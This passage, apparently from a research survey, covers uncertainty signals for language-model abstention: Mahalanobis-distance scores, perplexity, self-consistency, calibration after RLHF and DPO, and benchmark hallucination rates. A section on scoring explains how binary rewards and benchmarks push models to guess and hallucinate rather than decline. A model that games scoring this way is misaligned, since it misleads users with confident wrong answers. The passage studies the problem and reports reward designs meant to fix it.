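Suppose the data are one-dimensional, the training data have mean 0 and variance 1, and the background has mean 3 and variance 4. A point at 0.5 has an MD of 0.25 and a background distance of $2.5^2/4 = 1.56$, so its RMD is −1.31. A point at 3 has an RMD of 9 − 0 = 9. Negative scores suggest that a text is close to the training domain, and positive scores suggest that it is unfamiliar. In this example, both Gaussians are equally likely at an RMD of $\log 4$, or 1.39, rather than exactly at zero. This offset is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

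The background for summarisation was C4, a large collection of English web pages, and for translation it was ParaCrawl, a collection of sentence pairs from the web. The output version of RMD works the same way on $w$, except that the training Gaussian comes from the reference summaries or translations, while the background Gaussian comes from the model's own outputs on web text. This avoids needing reference summaries of web pages. It may also sharpen the contrast, because the model's outputs on web text can have the same defects as its outputs on other unfamiliar inputs.

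### A classifier detects shift but not its degree

Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to tell training embeddings from background ones, and used its raw score for "background" as the OOD score. They show that RMD reduces to this kind of linear score if the two Gaussians have the same covariance. If both variances in the example are 1, RMD becomes $x^2 - (x-3)^2 = 6x - 9$. A point at −10 then scores −69 and looks very familiar, even though it is ten standard deviations from the training mean. With the original variances of 1 and 4, the same point scores 57.75 and looks very unfamiliar.

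The table shows how well each score detected texts from a new source.

| New source | Perplexity | MD, input | RMD, input | Classifier, input | RMD, output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.958 |
| 38 publications | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Forum threads | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
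| Chats | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The classifier is the best detector of CNN and Daily Mail articles, but it scores them much like chats. RMD places articles from other news publishers between BBC articles and the far-shifted texts. The classifier probably scores news articles and chats alike because it needs only the features that best separate BBC articles from web pages, so any text without those features can get a high score. Distinguishing CNN and Daily Mail articles from chats matters for abstention because the summariser did much better on the articles.

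RMD can also help show which part of a text is unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and recomputed the score. In a news article with tweets pasted into it, removing a tweet lowered the score, while removing a sentence of the main text raised it.

### An unfamiliar source can still get good output

In translation, input RMD had an AUROC of at least 0.80 on eight test sets but only 0.389 on the ninth, legal texts, which no other score detected either. Legal texts shared the most vocabulary with the training data, with 48.8% of their distinct words appearing in a sample of it. They also got the best translations, averaging 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic quality score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.674 for held-out sentences from the training source. Medical texts were clearly shifted, with an AUROC of 0.840, but their average quality of 0.643 was only slightly below that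 of the held-out sentences. A system that declined every text from a new source would therefore lose many good translations.

Ren and colleagues relied mainly on human ratings of summary quality because automatic scores compare a summary with a reference, and the style of reference varies by dataset (one sentence for the BBC, several for CNN). Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles scored less than half as high as summaries of BBC articles on word overlap (0.226 compared with 0.474), but human raters gave the two groups similar scores (0.624 and 0.698).

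The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They read each document and rated its summary from 1 to 5, considering whether it was informative, faithful to the document and fluent. Three people rated each summary, and Ren and colleagues divided the median rating by five. They collected ratings for 100 documents from each of four sources.

The next table compares the scores with these ratings, using *Kendall's rank correlation*. The correlation is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. The signs are set so that a positive value means the score is useful.

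| Source of the documents | Average rating | Perplexity | RMD, input | RMD, output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBC | 0.698 | 0.256 | 0.015 | 0.053 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.624 | 0.186 | −0.033 | 0.177 |
| Reddit stories | 0.450 | 0.081 | 0.017 | 0.214 |
| Chats | 0.376 | 0.068 | 0.133 | 0.314 |
| All four together | 0.537 | 0.300 | 0.336 | 0.385 |

Perplexity correctly orders about 63% of pairs of BBC summaries but only 53% of pairs of chat summaries, ignoring ties. With 100 summaries per source, two unrelated rankings would often have a correlation of about 0.07, positive or negative, so perplexity's correlations for Reddit stories and chats are hard to distinguish from zero.

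Input RMD has almost no correlation with quality within three of the four sources, but the correlation is 0.336 when the sources are combined. Input RMD is useful mostly because it separates the sources, and the summariser does worse on some sources than on others. If all of a system's documents came from the BBC, input RMD would be nearly useless for deciding which summaries to show. Output RMD is more useful on the far-shifted texts because it also helps to rank summaries within each source.

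### Ignorance and ambiguity

Ren and colleagues explain why the two kinds of score complement each other by distinguishing two sources of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when a translator sees a dialect word for the first time. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is inherent in the task. For example, the English "you" can be "tu" or "vous" in French, and more training won't help a model tell which is right if the sentence has no clue about who is being addressed. Following earlier work on classifiers, Ren and colleagues treat perplexity as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and distance from the training data as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

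The division is less clear for language models. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model's output probabilities tend to be more evenly spread when it doesn't know an answer, so ignorance affects perplexity too. Distance measures only one cause of ignorance, because a model can also lack a fact about a familiar subject. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey, calls the two-way division too crude for large language models, though useful as a conceptual starting point. The experiments therefore support combining the two scores more strongly than the theory does.

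### Combining the two scores

Perplexity and RMD are on different scales, so Ren and colleagues converted each to a percentile rank before adding them. If $R(x)$ is the rank of a score in a list of $N$, counting from the most trustworthy,

$$PR(x) = 100\,\frac{R(x)}{N}, \qquad PR_{\text{sum}} = PR_{\text{perplexity}} + PR_{\text{RMD}}.$$

Suppose one summary in a list of 400 ranks 40th by perplexity and 320th by RMD. Its percentile ranks are 10 and 80, which add up to 90. A summary that ranks 160th by both has a sum of 80, so the system would show that summary first. The method needs no quality labels, but it needs a list of earlier scores to rank a new text against.

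The second method is a linear regression that predicts quality from perplexity and both RMD scores. Ren and colleagues trained it on a random tenth of the data, with an automatic quality score as the target. An operator would need reference summaries or translations to do the same.

For comparison, the table below includes two scores from separate models. The entailment score measures whether the document supports the summary. COMET is a large model fine-tuned on human ratings of translations, used here without a reference translation. The figures are rank correlations with human ratings for summaries and with BLEURT for translations.

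| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all sources | Translations, training source | Translations, all sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Entailment | 0.337 | 0.381 | – | – |
| COMET | – | – | 0.184 | 0.336 |
| Input RMD | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Rank sum, perplexity and input RMD | 0.186 | 0.358 | 0.321 | 0.361 |
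| Rank sum, perplexity and output RMD | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |
| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.422 | 0.318 | 0.352 |

On the mixed data, the best combination beats perplexity by 0.12 for summaries and 0.08 for translations. It also beats the separate models and takes almost no extra computation. On BBC articles alone, adding RMD to perplexity doesn't help, and the entailment score is clearly better.

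The lead of the rank sum, which combines perplexity with input RMD, over COMET also depends on mixing the sources. When Ren and colleagues calculated the correlation within each translation set, COMET did better on eight of ten sets. On passages from the Koran, the correlation was 0.359 for COMET, 0.222 for perplexity and 0.161 for the rank sum, so adding RMD to perplexity lowered the correlation. The rank sum does better overall because it captures differences in average quality between sources. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator had the same limitation.

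### Quality against abstention

To measure how much abstention improves the released outputs, which a rank correlation doesn't show, Ren and colleagues plotted average quality against the share of outputs withheld (the *quality-versus-abstention curve*). For both tasks, the combined scores gave the highest quality at almost every abstention rate. For summaries, the area under the curve was 0.458 with perplexity, 0.474 with output RMD, 0.478 with the rank sum and 0.481 with the regression. These areas are lower than the average rating of 0.537 with no abstention, so they probably don't cover the full range of abstention rates. Only the differences between them are informative, and those are modest.

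For translations, RMD alone did better than perplexity only when the system withheld more than about 65% of its outputs. Few operators would accept withholding that many, so perplexity is the better choice for a translation system that uses only one of them. The rank sum had an area of 0.647, compared with 0.644 for COMET and 0.627 for perplexity.

Ren and colleagues also tracked which sources the rank sum removed first. In summarisation, it removed the Reddit stories and chats first, and almost none of the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles until the system withheld more than 30% of the summaries. In translation, the Koran, film subtitles and noisy Reddit comments went first, and legal texts were among the last, as they should be given their high quality. The rank sum also distinguished between summaries from the same source. Among the CNN and Daily Mail articles, two of the three summaries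 with the worst rank sums were "All images are copyrighted".

How much this helps depends on the mix of inputs. The human evaluation used equal numbers of documents from the four sources, and the summariser did badly on two of those sources. A system that gets one chat for every hundred news articles would benefit much less.

### What is unfamiliar to a general-purpose model?

A summariser fine-tuned on BBC articles has a clear training domain. For a general-purpose model trained on a large part of the web, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text is blurry, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes. To get a clean test, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on simple stories with no spelling mistakes, then gave it stories with typos. A commercial model's training data are usually secret and too large to process. Even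 if they were accessible, an input's closeness to them wouldn't guarantee a good answer, because a model doesn't perform equally well on everything in its training data.

One workaround is to use examples of the task as the reference. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) did this for two *decoder-only* models, in which a single network reads the prompt and writes the reply, as in most current general-purpose models. They set aside 1,000 examples per dataset to fit scores such as RMD. They evaluated each score by its *prediction–rejection ratio*, the share of the possible gain over random abstention that it achieves, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

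With Mistral 7B, RMD scored between −0.14 and −0.05 on CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU, slightly worse than random. The plain probability of the answer scored between 0.33 and 0.63. On GSM8K, RMD scored much higher, at 0.39, but still below the plain probability, at 0.47. A hybrid of probability and MD averaged 0.47 over the four sets, almost the same as probability alone (0.48).

A larger comparison, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026), confirms this result. It tested 46 scores on three older open models and four datasets. MD and RMD were both among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a false answer needn't look unusual, since it comes from the same model as the true ones.

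These results don't contradict those of Ren and colleagues. Both studies tested each dataset separately, with reference examples from the same dataset, and output RMD was also close to useless within the BBC articles. These studies didn't test whether RMD would help a general-purpose model that receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar requests.

### Distance from correct answers

In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) got much better results by fitting the Gaussian only to tokens from answers already graded as good. For each token in a new answer, they measured the distance from these good-answer tokens at every layer, then averaged over the tokens. A linear regression combined the layer averages and the answer's probability into one score. Restricting the fit to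 good answers was essential, and on two datasets it raised the prediction–rejection ratio by 0.2 to 0.3.

The table gives this ratio for Llama 3.1 8B. MedQUAD contains medical questions with long answers. In the last two columns, the training examples came only from other datasets. The hybrid uses ranks instead of regression to combine the distance-based score with the answer's probability.

| Test set | Answer probability | Regression, same dataset | Regression, other datasets | Hybrid, other datasets |
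| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 | 0.770 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.283 |

This score measures how much an answer resembles earlier good answers, and no longer how unfamiliar an input is, so it is similar to the probes that predict correctness from hidden states. It shares their weakness, since the regression did worse than the plain probability on two of the four sets when the training examples came from elsewhere. The hybrid was safer, though its advantage over probability was large only on MMLU. Both versions added less than 8% to the running time, while methods that sample several answers added at least 315%.

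Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, use no reference data. They treat the choice of each token as a classification and measure how far the hidden state is from the point where the model would score another token higher. For a given alternative token, this distance is the gap between the two tokens' logits, divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The method would also need the average hidden state over the training data, but Liu and colleagues replace it with a point computed from the model's weights.

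On three sets of reasoning problems, this score had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.76 with Llama 3.2 3B and 0.72 to 0.78 with Qwen 2.5 7B. Perplexity had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.73 across the two models. Liu and colleagues note that the advantage can shrink on short answers like those in TriviaQA. Although the method comes from research on OOD detection, a distance based on logit gaps has more in common with MaxProb than with RMD. It indicates how close the model was to writing something else, and that distance can be very small even on a familiar problem.

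### Distances that rank backwards

An operator can also define "unfamiliar" relative to the requests a system is meant to handle, regardless of what the model saw in training. Saghir (2026) tested this with small open models in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, using ordinary texts as the reference and hateful, toxic or spam texts as the unusual group. On hateful tweets, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.444, so it tended to rate them as more normal than the ordinary ones. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so the features did contain information that distinguished the two groups.

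Unusual texts can be closer to the reference mean, on average, than ordinary texts if they form a tight cluster. A group's average squared distance from the reference mean is the squared distance of the group's own mean from it, plus the group's variance. If ordinary texts have mean 0 and variance 1, their average is 1. A group of unusual texts with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25 averages only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, although its centre is farther away. Saghir found this pattern in the hateful and toxic texts but not in the spam, where distance worked well.

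Text length can make a detector look better than it is. One score in the same study detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919, but the AUROC fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. News articles and chats also tend to differ in length, so length may partly explain why detection of far shifts was near-perfect in Ren and colleagues' tests.

The Gaussian assumption can also fail. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the lengths of embedding vectors in image models vary too much to fit it, and that rescaling every vector to the same length consistently improved detection across 44 models. Rescaling is easy to try on text, but it doesn't guarantee that larger distances will correspond to more errors. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026), a study of text classification that included new languages and sources, the performance of distance-based scores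 varied widely, and using them sometimes made the released predictions worse. Scores based on dropout performed comparatively well. An operator who wants to use distance therefore needs some graded examples of the unusual inputs, at least to check that wrong answers tend to have larger distances than correct ones.

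## What does training a model as an assistant do to these signals?

Nearly all the results in the five papers come from models trained only to predict text or do a single task. The assistants people use now are trained further, with rewards for replies that people or automatic checks approve of. The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and training then adjusts the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. This training changes the probabilities that MaxProb, self-consistency and semantic entropy depend on.

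### How a reward distorts probabilities

Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. A model trained to predict text does best by giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has a different effect. If the model writes A with probability $w$, its expected reward is

$$0.6w + 0.4(1-w) = 0.4 + 0.2w,$$

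which is highest at $w = 1$. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model towards writing A every time. All the samples then agree and the probability of A is close to 1, but A is still right only 60% of the time. On another question, where the best answer has a 95% chance of being right, the samples also all agree. Neither agreement nor probability can then tell the two questions apart, so a reward pursued to the end would ruin the ranking of answers as well as their calibration.

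Training usually stops well before that point. A common version also penalises the model for moving away from its original distribution $p$. If $r(y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible distribution is proportional to

$$p(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the reward equaled $\log p(y \mid x)$, this would be $p(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$, which is the original distribution at a lower temperature. Raising the temperature would then undo the distortion exactly. Real rewards also depend on things like tone and length, so they are unlikely to sharpen every question's probabilities by the same amount.

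### What one temperature can repair

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested this on RLHF versions of their own models, trained to be helpful and harmless. The probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. The researchers also cite earlier work on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like an ordinary language model run at a lower temperature. Both results suggest that this training mostly sharpened the original probabilities. The researchers warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

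On a question with fixed options, changing the temperature changes the model's confidence but not which option is most probable, so its accuracy stays the same. For example, if four options have probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the first to 0.68 and raises the others to 0.11 each.

For the same reason, a temperature can't correct a wrong choice, and it does little for abstention. With two options per question, the questions stay in the same order of confidence. With more options, the order can change a little. Suppose one question has a top option at 0.65 and three others that share the rest equally, and a second question has two options at 0.60 and 0.40. At a temperature of 2.5, the top probabilities become 0.40 and 0.54, so the second question now ranks higher. The new order isn't necessarily better.

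A single temperature also corrects only a model's overall overconfidence or underconfidence. If training made a model overconfident about law but not about medicine, any single temperature would leave at least one subject miscalibrated. In free text, the temperature applies to every token, so it changes what the model writes as well as how confident it looks.

### Agreement in meaning before and after training

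Kadavath and colleagues ran their test on a single family of models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 experiments on models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured confidence with a form of self-consistency, drawing 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouping them by meaning and taking the largest group's share of the answers.

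The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA, GSM8K and a set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a full sentence. Their calibration did not improve with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with model size, but that was on multiple-choice questions. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

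In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example conversations were both fairly well calibrated. A third version was trained further with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, and it was significantly miscalibrated. Learning to behave like an assistant is therefore not enough to make a model's probabilities poorly calibrated. The training objective seems to matter more, although this evidence comes from only one line of models.

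Nakkiran and colleagues explain the difference by what each objective penalises. Text prediction minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct text. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time on such questions. Lowering the 70% to 60%, and leaving the proportions within and outside the group as they were, changes the part of the loss that depends on this split from

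$$-0.6\log 0.7 - 0.4\log 0.3 = 0.696 \quad\text{to}\quad -0.6\log 0.6 - 0.4\log 0.4 = 0.673.$$

A miscalibrated model can therefore be improved easily, and long training on text should find the improvement. Perfect calibration of this kind has been proved equivalent to having no such improvement left. The claim that training finds these improvements is an assumption, supported only by partial proofs. Reward training and DPO don't minimise this loss, so nothing in them forces the confidence back to 60%.

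The correction also has to start with the first token, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, a model must already represent how likely it is to answer Paris, however it words the answer. To test this, the researchers trained small add-on matrices to predict, from GSM8K questions alone, the distribution of final answers that Qwen2.5 models would give. The models that could predict their own answers well were also better calibrated. The prediction test needs no answer key because it compares the predictions with the model's own answers.

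These results don't show that base models are better for abstention, because the study measured calibration and not AUROC. A model can be overconfident on every question and still usually give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, as Plaut and colleagues found in chat models on multiple-choice questions. The theory also assumes questions like those in the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The results do suggest that Si and colleagues found GPT-3's self-consistency overconfident partly because they sampled at temperature 0.7, which makes answers agree more often than they would at 1.

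### Confidence after long reasoning

When a model works through a problem before answering, it often can't represent its final answer at the start, so this explanation predicts worse calibration. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, written reasoning made calibration worse on the mathematics problems, even in base models that were calibrated when they answered at once. The base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, their most frequent answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples. With reasoning, the post-trained models were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder mathematics set.

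An operator who reads a 60% agreement rate as a 60% chance of being right would therefore withhold many correct answers to easy math problems and release too many wrong answers to hard ones. The operator would need a separate threshold for each kind of problem.

Other findings on reasoning models are mixed. According to the survey of earlier work in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), Mei and colleagues found that deeper reasoning can make models even more overconfident, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training often makes them worse at abstaining. But Yoon and colleagues and Mei and colleagues found that slow thinking and introspection can improve calibration. Part of the disagreement could be because some of these studies vary the training while others vary only the amount of reasoning.

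### Scoring that teaches guessing

Most reasoning models learn from a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward whenever the guess has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks score answers in the same way, so developers who optimise models for benchmarks train them to guess.

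Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a 10% chance of being right. The usual scoring gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. The first model abstains on all 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and scores 64 on average, with 36 wrong answers. If benchmarks also deducted a point for each wrong answer, the first model would still score 60, but the second would average 28. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't outweigh the many ordinary tests that reward guessing, and they want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention.

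A base model, trained only to predict text, already makes many errors. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory implies that its error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Later training could teach it to decline these questions, but a reward that scores abstaining the same as a wrong answer does not encourage it to.

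A model that tends to guess can still have a usable uncertainty signal. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A system that compared the three samples would have withheld the answer.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to guess by changing the reward. Their model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

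$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score. With a confidence of 0.8, a right answer gets a reward of 0.96 and a wrong one gets −0.64. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.2 gets −0.04. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the confidence $q$ equals $p$, where it is $p^2$. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating $p$ as its confidence.

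A logarithmic penalty for inaccurate confidence would favour wrong answers on hard questions. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average at an honest confidence of 0.5, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. The squared penalty avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1.

The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight passages, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the passages needed for the answer, so some questions were much harder than others. The table compares the new reward with the usual reward for correctness alone. "Other sets" is the average over six question sets that weren't used in training. Answer probability is the average probability of the answer's tokens, and the classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to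 predict whether the answers are right.

| Training reward and score | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness, classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
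| Correctness and calibration, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The new reward made the stated confidence both calibrated and informative, and it barely lowered accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1%, compared with 63.0% under the ordinary reward). With the ordinary reward, the model's error rate, ECE and Brier score were all 0.37 on HotpotQA and all 0.46 on the other sets. The three figures would also be equal for a model that claimed to be 100% sure of every answer, so the stated confidence had apparently become a constant.

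But the answer probability from that same overconfident model ranked HotpotQA answers best, with an AUROC of 0.72. It did slightly better than the specially trained confidence and required no new training. Damani and colleagues say that this score performs poorly because the model has usually settled on an answer while reasoning, which inflates the probability, and that is true of its calibration. The ranking advantage didn't carry over to the other datasets. On mathematics, with models trained on mathematics problems, the answer probability had an AUROC of only 0.52, compared with 0.67 for the new method and 0.78 for the classifier.

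The improvement in calibration came mostly from the reward, not from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its doubts lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, and wrote fewer than half as many tokens as it did with it. The ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high, and the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers to them could add up to more than 1.

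Rewarding the decision to abstain has been less successful so far. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B with a reward of $1-\tau$ for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for "IDK". The prompt specified the threshold $\tau$. Four variants, each run three times, gave no consistent gains. Each run used only 504 questions, so the result may not hold for longer training.

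Terven and colleagues got better results when they left the model's answers unchanged and trained a separate add-on to judge them. They compared this judge with the original model's P(True), rescaled on 500 graded questions. On TriviaQA, the judge raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. It also beat P(True) when they applied it to Natural Questions without adjustment, but a system that never answered would have scored higher than both.

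### How often current models guess

Commercial models now differ widely in how often they decline. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering, for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The current version, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes, leaves out questions that had become too easy. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly:

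$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}.$$

In the example above, the guesser's rate would be 100% and the other model's 0%, though both have learned the same 60 answers.

The lowest rates Artificial Analysis lists are 4% each, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. A model doesn't need much knowledge to get a low rate, since the third-lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. When the test launched in 2025, the lowest rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, while the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 48% (Artificial Analysis, 2025). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had rates more than three times Haiku's.

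A model can also have a high rate when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has the best net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale suggests, the model answers about 12% of the questions wrong. These wrong answers are roughly 57% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, but only 13% of its right and wrong answers together. The second figure is the selective risk, leaving out any partly right answers, and is the one that matters to a user deciding whether to believe an answer.

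The test measures how readily a model answers, not how good its uncertainty signals are. A wrong answer counts the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.2 or 0.99. A model that answers everything may still have token probabilities or samples that separate its right answers from its wrong ones very well, and an operator could use them to withhold the doubtful answers. If a model already declines when its confidence is low, its remaining errors are likely to be the confident ones, which are the hardest to catch with any of these signals.

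## Which signal works best when all are tested on the same questions?

The choice of signal depends first on which model outputs are available. Some companies' interfaces return only text, others also return token probabilities, and only someone who runs the model can read its hidden states. The table lists what each signal requires when it is used.

| Signal | Needs | Model calls per question | Works with text only |
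| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MaxProb | Probabilities of the labels or option letters | 1 | No |
| Probability of the answer | Token probabilities | 1 | No |
| Self-consistency | Several samples and a rule for matching them | About 10 | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | Several samples and an entailment model; token probabilities for the full version | About 10 | Count-based version only |
| P(True) | The probability of "True"; often judged examples or samples too | 2 or more | Only by asking repeatedly |
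| Stated confidence | Nothing beyond the reply | 1 | Yes |
| P(IK) or a probe | Hidden states, and graded answers for training | 1 pass over the question | No |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Hidden states, training texts and background texts | 1 | No |
| Check by a second model | Another model | 2 or more | Yes |

The table leaves out set-up costs, such as grading answers to train P(IK).

### Why the five papers don't settle the question

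The five papers used different models: BERT-base, Anthropic's base models, GPT-3, fine-tuned summarisation and translation models, and OPT. Their measures of success also differed. Varshney and colleagues used the area under the risk-coverage curve, Si and colleagues used accuracy at fixed coverage, and Ren and colleagues used correlation with quality ratings. Only Kuhn and colleagues tested a signal proposed in another of the five papers, P(True).

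Similar figures may not be comparable. On TriviaQA, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on an Anthropic model, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on OPT. The gap doesn't show which signal is better, because the models differed and the signals were scored on separating different groups. A fair comparison needs the same model, questions and grading.

### Clear and ambiguous questions

*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared four signals on the same questions using PaLM, a large model from Google. The first was the plain probability of the answer. The second, *repetition*, was the share of ten samples that exactly matched the greedy answer, and is closely related to self-consistency. The third, *diversity*, was 1 minus the ratio of different answers to samples. The fourth was a version of P(True) that also showed the model its ten samples.

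Besides AUROC, they reported the largest share of questions the system could answer while keeping at least 80% of its answers right. The table leaves out diversity, which mostly did worse than repetition. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model and questions | AUROC, probability | AUROC, repetition | AUROC, P(True) | Coverage, probability | Coverage, repetition | Coverage, P(True) |
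| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM, clear NQ | 0.843 | 0.830 | 0.712 | 44.2% | 45.4% | 9.0% |
| PaLM, TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.740 | 87.6% | 88.1% | 81.8% |
| PaLM, AmbigQA | 0.731 | 0.821 | – | 17.4% | 26.2% | – |
| PaLM, date missing | 0.757 | 0.797 | – | 9.4% | 13.5% | – |
| PaLM, place missing | 0.759 | 0.800 | – | 10.4% | 13.7% | – |
| Flan-PaLM, clear NQ | 0.833 | 0.797 | – | 70.7% | 71.2% | – |
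| Flan-PaLM, AmbigQA | 0.698 | 0.794 | – | 27.3% | 52.9% | – |

On clear questions, sampling ten answers worked barely better than using the probability of a single answer. P(True) did much worse, and Cole and colleagues dropped it from the later tests.

Repetition did much better on AmbigQA, which comes from Natural Questions that raters found ambiguous. An example is "Where does the new fallout game take place?", which doesn't say which game is meant. For these questions, PaLM first wrote an interpretation and then answered it. An answer counted as right if it matched the answer to any accepted interpretation. If $d$ stands for an interpretation, the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is

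$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q).$$

The probability of a single written output is only one term of this sum, while repeated sampling estimates the whole sum. Suppose two interpretations are equally likely and each leads to the same answer 90% of the time. An output that combines one of the interpretations with that answer has a probability of 0.45, but about nine in ten samples give that answer.

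However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity. Cole and colleagues note that some interpretations are long, which makes the output's probability less useful whether or not the question is ambiguous, so part of repetition's lead may come from the extra text. It would also be hard for the system to use repetition only on ambiguous questions, because the best method for recognising them was right 58% of the time on a set where 53% of the questions were ambiguous.

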